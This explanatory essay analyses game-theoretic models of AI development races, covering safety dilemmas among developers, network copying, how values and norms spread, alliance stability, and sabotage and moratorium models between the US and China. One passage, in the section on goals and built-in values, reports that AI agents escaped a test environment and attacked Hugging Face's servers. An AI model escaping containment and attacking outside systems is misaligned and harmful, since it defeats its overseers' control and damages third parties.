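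That is hard to do early, when a rule would be most useful, because little is known about a technology's dangers before people use it widely. The regulator would also have to know how much faster unsafe work is. If it is three times as fast, the dilemma zone runs from a risk of 67% to 89%, so a ban at 60% would now lower the developers' payoffs. Han describes later versions of the model in which fines, rewards and voluntary commitments partly deal with this uncertainty.

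The claim that a ban does harm at low risk also rests on a narrow measure of welfare, the average payoff of the developers. The public appears nowhere in it. An earlier finish counts as a gain, and a disaster costs nobody anything except what the developers would have earned. Suppose instead that a disaster also costs outsiders k times the value of the prize, and that two unsafe developers face one disaster between them. All-round safety is then better for society when

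p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k).

With s at 1.5 and k at 1, this threshold is 17% instead of 33%. With k at 9, it is about 3%. The developers don't bear this damage, so the copying threshold stays at 78%, and the dilemma covers most of the range. For a technology that could kill many people, the region where haste is good for everyone would nearly disappear.

The modellers also tested a form of shared disaster, in which a safe developer loses some or all of its earnings when its unsafe rival fails. The thresholds stay the same in a short race, but this offers little reassurance because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings left to lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a loser may value a rival's safe victory, which a disaster would take away.

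### Sprints and marathons

The modellers' article in The Conversation, *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, calls short races sprints and long ones marathons, and says that sprints need regulation more urgently. This is because developers in a marathon care about what they earn along the way. If the main example runs for a million rounds instead of 100, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, against a market income of 4. An unsafe developer still gets a larger share of the market because it is faster, but when customers learn of its conduct, its safe rival takes the whole market for that round.

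In this example, the chance of being found out is 50% in each round, and the risk of disaster is 20%. Each cell gives the average payoff per round for the developer named on the left.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer | 0.96 | 1.2 |

A developer now earns more by being safe whatever its rival does, so safety spreads through copying. Yet two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each, compared with 1 each for two safe ones, because safety costs money. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which unsafe work takes the place of cooperation. At this detection rate, developers would do best by all being unsafe when the risk is below 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator in this position should encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less.

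The advice depends heavily on the cost of safety. In the example, safety costs each safe developer 1 a round, half its income of 2. If it cost a quarter of that income or less, two safe developers would earn at least as much as two unsafe ones at any level of risk, so there would be no reason to encourage unsafe conduct. The calculation again leaves out the effect on customers. When they abandon an unsafe product, the model counts the income that moves from one developer to another, but not the harm they avoided.

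When nobody ever finds out about unsafe work, the reversed dilemma comes from conditionally safe developers. They have the advantage over unsafe ones once the risk passes 25%, although developers as a group would earn more from unsafe work up to a risk of 50%. This gap arises because the payoff formula exempts a conditionally safe developer from the risk of disaster, even though it works unsafely from the second round on against an unsafe rival. When the modellers let a disaster strike both sides equally, the 25% threshold rises to 50% and the gap closes.

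Detection matters much less in a short race. A developer caught acting unsafely loses one round's market income, a few points at most, and can still win a prize worth 100 a round. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher penalty, in which the developer loses its market income in later rounds too, but the outcome stayed the same. Detection would change the outcome only if it took away some of the prize or slowed the developer down.

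It is unclear whether the AI race is a sprint or a marathon. Developers earned large revenues from AI products in 2026, as in a marathon, but some of their leaders expected decisive systems within a few years, as in a sprint. Companies that disagree about the length of the race would weigh the same revenue and prize differently. The modellers treat AGI as the goal of a single race, but they acknowledge that it may require solving several problems, each with its own race of a different length.

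### Who competes with whom

In the models so far, any developer can meet and copy any other. Real companies compete in some markets and not in others, and a few compete almost everywhere. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts developers on networks where each races and copies only its neighbors. It keeps two strategies, always safe and always unsafe, and compares four kinds of network.

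| Network | Developers | How they are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed | 100 | Everyone races everyone |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | Each has four neighbors |
| Scale-free | 1,000 | Newcomers tend to join developers that already have many links |
| Clustered scale-free | 1,000 | Newcomers join both ends of an existing link, so a developer's rivals often race each other too |

In both kinds of scale-free network, developers have four links on average, but most have few and a handful, called hubs, have very many. The researchers generated ten networks of each kind and ran the simulation 25 times on each network.

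The lattice behaved almost exactly like the fully mixed population, even when each developer had eight neighbors, so having only a few local rivals doesn't protect safety. The scale-free networks did change the outcome. In short races, safe work survived across much more of the dilemma zone, though not all of it. In long races at low risk, unsafe work became more common, which usually raised developers' earnings in the model, but it also spread somewhat into conditions where it no longer raised them. Clustering strengthened all these effects.

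An invented example, in which each hub has 40 small neighbors, shows how safe conduct can spread. The race is short and the risk is 50%, so two safe developers get 50 each, two unsafe ones get 37.5 each, and an unsafe developer gets 75 against a safe one. A hub that turns unsafe while its neighbors are safe earns 40 × 75, or 3,000, but its earnings fall to 1,500 once the neighbors copy it. A safe hub whose neighbors copy it earns 2,000. The safe hub then looks more successful, and an unsafe hub linked to it will probably switch. A hub's earnings depend on the conduct it spreads, whereas a small developer can cut corners without changing what most of its rivals do.

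The example works because a hub's payoff is the total from all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the scale-free networks behaved much like the uniform ones. The benefit of unequal connections therefore depends on whether companies copy the competitor with the largest total profit or the one with the best return per market. Hubs have extra influence only in the first case. The study doesn't show which of these real AI companies do, and its networks come from standard formulas rather than data on who competes with whom.

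### A few developers that never cut corners

The researchers then made some developers "safety zealots", which stay safe no matter how little they earn, starting with the best-connected. In a short race with a 50% risk, converting these hubs sharply increased safety across the network. Converting developers with a moderate number of links added less, and the gains soon leveled off. At a risk of 10%, where developers earn the most from unsafe work, the same zealots reduced it much more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues see this as an advantage for a regulator that doesn't know the risk, because holding a few hubs to safe work helps a lot if the danger is high and gives up little benefit if it is low.

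In a long race, one zealot among 1,000 developers, placed at the largest hub, brought the whole network to safe work in most runs. This happened even at a risk of 10%, where the developers would have earned more by being unsafe, so the zealot did harm by the model's own measure. In the fully mixed population, which has no hubs, turning a tenth of the developers into zealots hardly affected the rest.

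Extra help for a few well-connected zealots improved the short race only slightly, whether the researchers gave them so much money that any neighbor comparing payoffs would copy them or let them work faster. There were too few zealots to remove the dilemma, however successful they looked.

These results support starting regulation with the AI companies that many others race against and imitate, which may or may not be the ones with the most dangerous systems. A hub in this model has more rivals than other developers, but it doesn't have better technology. Every unsafe developer moves at the same speed, and a hub is no closer to the prize. In practice, a laboratory could have the most advanced model while competing in only one market, and a large cloud company could compete in dozens with a mediocre one.

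### Can copying describe a handful of leading developers?

Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and each watches the others closely, employs people to predict what they will do, and knows that they will respond. A developer also needs to see how a strategy turned out before copying it, and if the race to AGI happens only once, there may be no later race in which to use what it learned.

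The modellers' published work suggests two replies. First, the field is larger than it looks. They write in The Conversation that there are in practice "hundreds of 'AI races'", between companies and between countries, for goals as different as digital marketing and military hardware. On this view, the population is everyone who develops AI, and developers carry habits from small races into large ones. Second, the model already covers races with few teams. Han and colleagues expected that a race might end with "only a few or even two" teams, which is one reason they began with pairs and then extended the analysis to larger groups.

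The first reply is plausible for ordinary practice, such as how long start-ups test a product before release, though none of these papers measures whether habits do carry over. The second reply is weaker. The pairs and groups in the model are small, but their members come from a large population, and they learn from developers they may never have raced. The results change if the population itself is small. When Z developers race in pairs and copy one another by the same rule, safety has the edge in a short race only if

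p > 1 − (Z − 2)/[(3Z − 2)s].

With s at 1.5, the threshold is 100% for two developers, 85% for five, 81% for ten and 78% for 100. With two developers and a risk of 90%, a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one, which earns 15. The safe developer sees that its rival is doing better and copies it, although each would earn 50 if both were safe. The same thing happens if five developers compete in one race, because an unsafe developer always earns more than a safe one.

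Two companies that thought ahead would not make this mistake. At a risk of 90%, each can see that turning unsafe against a safe rival would cut its payoff from 50 to 15, so if both start out safe, they stay safe. Copying a successful rival is a poor strategy when the rival's success came from the copier's loss, which happens more often in a small field. Models of foresight and trust therefore better describe the choice to race among a handful of laboratories that study one another. Copying may still describe how the many developers behind them decide how much care is normal, provided they can see what the successful companies did. A start-up can see a rival's revenue and release dates, but usually not the tests it skipped.

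## How do values pass through teams and alliances?

Under the copying rule, a developer becomes careful only if careful rivals earn more. But people can also come to care about safety because a colleague convinces them or an employer expects it. Participants in the 2017 Tokyo workshop thought that anyone who wants to advance needs a robust way of passing on values. Rosa and colleagues wrote in their notes on the meeting that "value propagation is key." They thought that the allocation of resources strongly influences whose values spread, and that the same problems recur at levels from the team to the government. GoodAI hoped to use what it learned about AI races to align the values of its own staff and partners.

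The workshop offered no model of how values pass through teams and alliances. Rosa and colleagues did not define a value, explain how one actor passes it to another, or consider what happens when funders and people motivated by their convictions want different things.

### Goals, norms and built-in values

Value propagation can mean that team members come to hold the same goals. If an engineer finds a fault the night before a launch, whether she reports it depends partly on what she and her colleagues see as the company's purpose.

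The spread of values can also mean that other actors adopt a norm, which is a standard of conduct that they expect of each other. A company can follow a norm without sharing the goal behind it, for example by publishing its safety tests only because its customers expect them. Norms matter to a race because they affect trust. A developer that knows its rivals' standards can better predict whether they will show restraint if it does.

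Finally, it can mean that the winner of the race builds its own values into its systems. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and those choices affect millions of people who had no part in making them. A developer's enmity (how bad it thinks a rival's safe victory would be) is lower if it expects the rival's system to pursue acceptable goals.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A company's AI systems may not behave in line with its staff's beliefs about safety. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but in July 2026 its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, describes the attack as foreseeable and avoidable.

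Some participants in Tokyo warned that actors who compromise too much may end up with values too diluted to have any effect. They also doubted that anyone could define universal human values, since people disagree even about privacy and human rights.

### Hiring and departures

People take their values with them when they change jobs. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals, one of which is that AI safety become "a universal practice backstopped by law". Starting Anthropic let the founders run a company by their own values, but it also added a competitor to the race.

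Departures also change the company left behind. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from 2026, lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. According to Not For Private Gain, the head of safety systems announced his departure a few days before the Hugging Face attack. A company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, so the number of closures alone doesn't show that OpenAI cares less about safety. Both sources are also critical of the company.

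Growth can change a company's values even if nobody leaves. Suppose a laboratory has 100 people who give safety an average priority of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it hires 400 more who average 0.4, the company's average falls to 0.5, although nobody has changed their mind. The newcomers may adopt the original staff's outlook in time, but they outnumber that staff four to one and hear mostly from each other.

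### Charters and company structure

Founders who expect newcomers to outnumber them can write their values into the company's documents. Staff can then appeal to the wording, but whoever controls the documents can change it. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement over nine annual tax filings, the last of which removed every reference to safety. OpenAI said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

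Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* connects the new wording to the company's need for money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its models. In late 2024 it raised another $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no cap on profits. The workshop's claim about resources fits this case well. Investors could make their money depend on a structure that gave profit more weight, without having to persuade OpenAI's staff to value profit. That does not prove that investors asked OpenAI to remove the word "safely".

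Public officials then used their power to preserve some of the old values. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would appoint the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance.

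The committee is less independent than these powers suggest. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only exception until September 2026, when the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined him. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff of its own to help oversee the company. Even if it shares the company's mission, a part-time committee that relies on the company for information may not learn of a problem in time.

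### How norms reach rivals

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the spread of norms between states into stages. At first, committed people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that a practice is wrong, or that a new one is a duty. The norm spreads slowly until it reaches a tipping point, which rarely comes before a third of all states have accepted it. The tipping point also requires acceptance by the states without which the norm could not achieve its purpose.

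Other states then adopt the norm in a cascade, even without much pressure at home, because they care about their reputation and want to belong. In the last stage, officials take the norm for granted and stop debating it. One of Finnemore and Sikkink's examples is the ban on land mines. About 60 states, or a third of the total, supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

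Published safety policies spread among AI developers in a similar way. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that set out when it would need stronger safeguards before developing more capable models. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. California later made this a legal requirement for the largest developers.

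The norm of publishing a safety policy has spread further than the norm of stopping development at a critical level of capability. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new policy to comply with Californian law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older policy, which remains in effect, and found the new one weaker. The older policy requires OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and to work with outsiders to test its safeguards. The new policy omits the duty to stop and says only that the company "may" seek outside input. However, OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law for breaking the new policy, not the older one.

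Something similar happened after Dario Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman agreed with the call and supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors and set rules for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. These rules matter because people who move between companies and their assessors can carry loyalties with them. OpenAI, a leading rival of Amodei's company, had taken up this part of his proposal within about two months. But The Tribune also cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both continued to release advanced models, and delaying a product costs a company much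 more than letting evaluators in.

Finnemore and Sikkink's account fits companies less well than states. A developer that slows down may lose its customers, whereas a state that gives up land mines seldom loses its place in the world to one that keeps them. Concern for reputation also affects conduct most when others can see it, and outsiders can read a company's policy but can't inspect its unreleased models. A third of ten developers is three or four, so a norm could reach that level quickly, but one leading company's refusal might defeat the norm's purpose.

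### Partnerships and the promise to assist a rival

A partner can also limit a company's ability to act on its values. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if its mission required it. According to Not For Private Gain, the restructuring of October 2025 ended that freedom. The software developer Simon Willison traced the AGI term through OpenAI's announcements and reported on 27 April 2026 that it appeared to have ended altogether (Willison, 2026).

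OpenAI made a more unusual commitment in its charter, first published in April 2018. It was concerned that the late stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. People often call this the merge-and-assist clause, although OpenAI did not promise to merge.

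The clause depends on low enmity, since OpenAI would be helping a rival to win. If it worked, it would remove a competitor just when a close race is most dangerous. But the leader would have to believe the promise well in advance, and the wording gives it little assurance because OpenAI decides whether a project shares its values and how close that project is to success. When two companies are nearly level, each can also believe that it is ahead. If Amodei's forecast at Davos of a year or two was right, some developer had already met the two-year condition, but OpenAI could argue that it was that developer itself.

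OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited both the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The restructuring removed the cap, but the clause survived because OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general to publish the charter as the principles by which the new company will carry out its mission. An attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office called the charter "one of the key concessions". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this but noted that OpenAI had not put the clause into the new company's certificate of incorporation, which it would have to do to make the promise legally binding.

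It is unclear how much weight OpenAI still gives the promise. In April 2026, Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles* without repeating the promise. He wrote only that he expected OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and to describe how it was preparing to use it.

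Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). They also praised competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Shared standards would make every developer more careful while the race continued, whereas one developer would leave the race under the clause.

### A model of mutual influence

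The statistician Morris DeGroot described in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974) how opinions could converge in a group whose members influence each other. Each member starts with an opinion, expressed as a number. In every round, each replaces its opinion with a weighted average of all the opinions, including its own. If xⱼ(t) is member j's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j, then

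xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t),

where each member's weights add up to 1.

Suppose three teams rate the priority of safety at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If each team updates its rating by giving all three equal weight, they will agree on the average, about 0.53, after one round.

Now suppose the third team listens to nobody, while the other two still give everyone equal weight. The first two teams move to 0.53 in the first round, as before, but the third stays at 0.2, so the other two keep moving down toward it.

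| Round | First team | Second team | Third team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

In the end, all three teams are at 0.2. The third team prevailed without a better argument or a majority, because the others listened to it while it ignored them.

A team doesn't have to be completely deaf to dominate. When the group reaches a consensus, that consensus is an average of the starting opinions, weighted by each team's influence π:

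πⱼ = π₁w₁ⱼ + π₂w₂ⱼ + … + πₙwₙⱼ,

with the influences adding up to 1. A team is influential if influential teams listen to it. If the third team gives itself a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, its influence is 62.5%, and the group settles at about 0.39.

The model makes the workshop's claim about resources more precise. Money and chips help a team spread its values if they make others listen to it, as when a small laboratory depends on a cloud company for computing power, or if they let the team ignore everyone else. Resources that do neither have no effect on the consensus.

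If two teams refuse to listen, the group may never reach consensus. With the first team fixed at 0.9 and the third at 0.2, the second ends halfway between them at 0.55, and the disagreement is permanent. In a later variant by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, people stay partly attached to their starting opinions. If each of the three teams gives half the weight to its starting opinion and half to the current average, they end at about 0.72, 0.52 and 0.37. This variant may better describe an alliance whose members influence each other but never fully agree.

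DeGroot's equation can describe engineers, companies or governments equally well, which gives some support to the idea that similar problems recur at every level. The remedies differ, however, because a manager can overrule or dismiss an engineer who won't listen, but companies in an alliance can't dismiss each other, and governments have no common superior. The model also leaves out new evidence. Because each new opinion is an average of old ones, the group can never become more cautious than its most cautious member was at the start, whereas a serious accident might make everyone more cautious at once.

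### Why join an alliance, and why stay?

Developers may agree that safety is important and still leave others to provide it. After the Tokyo workshop, Rosa and colleagues asked, as one of their open questions, what incentive there is to join an alliance and stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett studied that question for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). By his test, an alliance is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

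Suppose ten developers can each pause or continue. A developer that pauses loses 3.5 points. Its pause also lowers the risk of disaster, which gives all ten developers, including itself, 1 point each. A developer that pauses alone therefore has a net loss of 2.5 points, so no developer will do so. If all ten pause, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 points.

Suppose the members of an alliance jointly choose what is best for the group. In an alliance of k members, each member's pause brings the group a benefit of k and a loss of 3.5. An alliance of three will therefore not pause, but an alliance of four will.

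| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | none outside | 9 |

The stable alliance has four members. If one leaves, the other three stop pausing and the one that left loses its gain of 0.5. An outsider that joined would gain 1.5 instead of 4, so it stays out. In an alliance of five or more, a member can leave knowing that the rest will continue to pause. The ten developers together gain 26 from the alliance of four, out of a possible 65.

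Raising the cost of a pause makes the stable alliance larger but does not improve the result. At a cost of 8.5, the alliance has nine members, and each gains only 0.5. This agrees with one of Barrett's main findings, that many countries will sign a self-enforcing agreement only when cooperation adds little to what they would get without it.

The calculation assumes that every extra pause helps by the same amount, which may be wrong for AI. If one reckless developer can cause the whole disaster, a pause by nine out of ten may be worth nothing. If the benefit of 10 arrives only when all ten pause, an alliance of ten is stable, because a member that leaves cuts its own payoff from 6.5 to 0. However, the same requirement lets any one developer ruin the agreement.

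Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended that alliances welcome new members and let them enter gradually, starting with low-stakes cooperation such as joint work on safety research. Such cooperation seems easy to start because, if a developer gives up 0.8 units to do something that gives everyone 1 unit, each developer will do it even without an alliance. Members may learn from this work that their partners are competent and honest, but not which partners would stay if they had to give up 3.5 units to do so.

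They also proposed a free and anonymous "AI safety helpline" for developers that want advice without revealing what they are working on. This would spread safe practices to companies that no alliance could recruit, but it would also remove a possible reason to join one. If members shared research only with each other, and it was worth more than 2.5 to each of them, no member would gain by leaving an alliance of any size.

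### What common values change

Common values can have the same effect as a benefit reserved for members if a developer that deserts the alliance loses something it cares about, such as the respect of its own researchers. In an alliance of five or more, a deserter saves 3.5 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own pause, for a net gain of 2.5. If it would lose more than 2.5 in other ways, it stays, and all ten developers can form a stable alliance.

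Values can also make a threat believable. The ten members could announce that if anyone leaves, they will all resume. Members that care only about their payoffs wouldn't follow through, because after one desertion the other nine get 5.5 each by continuing to pause and nothing by resuming. A potential deserter can work this out and ignore the threat. But the threat is believable if the members consider a broken agreement void, or couldn't justify to their staff continuing to pause while a rival cheated. A deserter then gets 0 instead of 9. The drawback is that a misread action could end a pause that everyone wanted to keep.

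Caring about the other developers has a stranger effect. In this case, each developer gives every other developer's payoff some fraction of the weight it gives its own, and the alliance chooses whatever is best by its members' new values.

| Weight on each other developer's payoff | Developers that pause | Combined payoff of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 26 |
| 5% | 3 | 19.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 13 |
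| 30% | 10 | 65 |

At a weight of 5%, three members find it worth pausing because they also value the benefit to the seven outsiders. A fourth member can then leave without ending the pause, so a little goodwill makes the alliance smaller. Each developer chooses to pause regardless of what the others do only when the weight passes about 28%. These numbers come from the invented case, but they show why a general sense of shared purpose may not be enough to hold an alliance together. A specific commitment to stay, with a real penalty for breaking it, holds the alliance together better than mild concern for the other members.

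### How competition can erode values

Competition can lead a developer to break a commitment even if its staff care about safety as much as before. Suppose a developer would lose respect worth 3 by deserting an alliance of ten. That is enough to keep it in the alliance while pausing costs 3.5. If the market grows and a pause comes to cost 5.5 in lost customers, the developer would gain 4.5 by deserting. This outweighs the lost respect, so it leaves.

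It can also change which developers have influence. Imagine two companies of equal size, one that gives safety a priority of 0.9 and another that gives it 0.2. The careful company grows by 50% a year, while the other doubles each year. After three years, the careful company has about 30% of their combined resources. If influence is proportional to resources, the average priority, weighted by influence, has fallen from 0.55 to 0.41, although neither company has changed its own. Recruitment and funding can also lower the priority of safety within each company when new staff and investors come mainly for the growth.

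If the careful company were the one that doubled each year, the average would instead rise to 0.69. That could happen if scarce researchers preferred to work there or customers paid more for its products. But they would first need to tell which company was careful, and a company can publish a safety policy without following it.

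## What changes when the racers are governments?

Unlike companies, governments can ban the sale of chips to a rival country, take over a developer or direct its research, and sabotage a foreign project. They also have more to fear from losing a race, because a company may lose its customers, while a state may expect to lose its security or independence. If a company breaks a contract, the other side can sue, but no court can make the United States or China keep a promise to the other. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder between sovereign states.

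### How company races and state races affect each other

Governments could in principle solve the companies' problem by requiring both to be careful. In the case of companies A and B, a fine worth 20 was enough to make either one careful. But if each government values the result exactly as its own company does, the two governments face the same prisoner's dilemma. Each would like to leave its own company free while the other government fines the other company.

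A government that also counts the harm to its citizens has more reason to impose the fine. If H is this extra loss in a disaster, on the same scale as the company's payoff, each government's payoff is its company's payoff minus H times the risk of disaster. When the other government fines, a government gets 57 − 0.05H by fining and 73.6 − 0.2H by not fining, so fining is better if H is above about 111. When the other government doesn't fine, it gets 22.4 − 0.2H by fining and 36 − 0.4H by not fining, so fining is better if H is above 68. Between 68 and 111, the governments are playing chicken. Each does better by fining only if the other doesn't, and each would prefer that the other government be the one to fine.

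Companies can move these thresholds by changing how their government sees the foreign rival. The figures above assume that the government values a safe win by the rival at 20. If companies persuade it that such a win would be worth nothing, the thresholds rise to about 163 and 110. A government with an H of 120 would previously have fined its company whatever the other government did. Now it prefers not to fine if the other government does, although the technology is no safer.

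In the United States, the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat. Some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say, but the government still depends on developers to tell it how close anyone is to AGI, and those developers may gain if the answer alarms it.

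The contest between states also changes what companies race for. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A developer that expects such a program can compete for government money as well as customers. Commercial interests can also conflict with the aims of a government that thinks it is in a race, since a chipmaker can profit from supplying both sides. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for instance by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

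### When sabotage is the equilibrium

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China for the research organisation RAND. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each state sabotages the other. Root then adds decisive weapons, repetition and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse, and finally shared risks that accumulate, which could make cooperation possible.

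Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state gains 10 in a year if both cooperate and 5 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gains 12 and its victim gains 3. Each state then gains more by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

Suppose a state that sabotages alone has a 30% chance of building what Root calls a "wonder weapon", which adds 200 to its owner's payoff and subtracts 200 from the victim's. The saboteur's expected payoff rises from 12 to 72, and the victim's falls from 3 to −57. Each state is then more tempted to sabotage and has more to lose by trusting the other.

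Root finds that repetition worsens the rivalry, which is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation easier. In a simplified example without the weapon, there is always a 90% chance of another year, and cooperation is worth 10 a year to each state, for an expected total of 100. A state that sabotages gets 12 in the first year and 5 a year from the mutual sabotage that follows, for a total of 12 + 45 = 57, so cooperation can hold. But this assumes that the victim can retaliate as hard as before. If the first act of sabotage gives the saboteur a lasting lead worth 15 a year, its total is 12 + 135 = 147, and a longer contest increases the reward for striking early.

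AI could produce a lead like that. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead might grow quickly once a developer automates AI research, because each improvement in AI would speed up the next. If rivals can instead copy each breakthrough within months, the lead fades and the threat of retaliation becomes an effective deterrent again.

A state may also strike preemptively because it fears being struck first. Suppose it loses 50 if it strikes first and 80 if it is struck. If neither side strikes, it thinks its rival has a 10% chance of a breakthrough that would make it lose 200, so its expected loss is 20, too low to justify striking. But if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to strike first, its expected loss from waiting is above 50, and it does better by striking. The rival can reason the same way, so each may attack because it expects the other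 to.

The accumulating risks in Root's last version include misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and proliferation. In the case of the lasting lead, suppose that each year after sabotage starts carries some chance of a disaster that ends all gains for both states. Once that chance passes about 5% a year, which adds up to 40% over ten years, a state that expects the other to cooperate does better by cooperating too. The risk does less to restrain a state that expects its rival to sabotage anyway, because that state would face much of the danger whatever it did.

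### When a moratorium serves self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six colleagues ask when a purely self-interested state would choose to halt development. In their model, two states each decide once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work). Pausing makes a state slower, but it can still win. A state that wins after pausing has no risk of losing control of its AI, while one that wins by racing has a 15% chance of doing so.

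Their model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1 and works like enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W. The harm from uncontrolled AI, C, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Technological uncertainty is σ, and a higher σ gives the weaker state a better chance of winning.

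If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that pauses is safe if it wins, but a rival that races can still win and cause a disaster that affects both. Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much a state gains in speed by racing. If P now stands for the state's own chance of winning when both do the same, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

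C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

The two conditions produce four cases, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. The table gives the values of C for each world when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Leader's advantage, Δ | Preemption: both race | Trust: both pause or both race | Subversion: only the laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
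|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

When W is 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 0. A C of 1.6 therefore means that a state sees disaster as 1.6 times as far below a rival's victory as its own victory is above it. Two equal states with this view are just willing to pause together, but they could also end up racing. A pause would be certain only if they thought disaster almost nine times as bad.

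The table also shows that export controls can have opposite effects. Suppose chip controls increase the leader's advantage from 0.1 to 0.2. If C is 4, the controls help by making a joint pause the only stable outcome. If C is 3, they rule out a joint pause and leave the laggard racing alone.

Reducing W makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can pause together once C reaches about 0.8, and they are certain to pause if C is above 5.9. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, gives one reason W might be lower than governments fear. He argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against superintelligence. A state that came second could then still deter an attack.

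Greater uncertainty also helps. Doubling σ to 0.2 while W stays at 1 lowers the two thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners now improves a state's chances of winning by less. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one state always wins in their formula, so σ describes how much luck affects the result. A government that thought nobody could build superintelligence might have other reasons to pause, or might see no need to.

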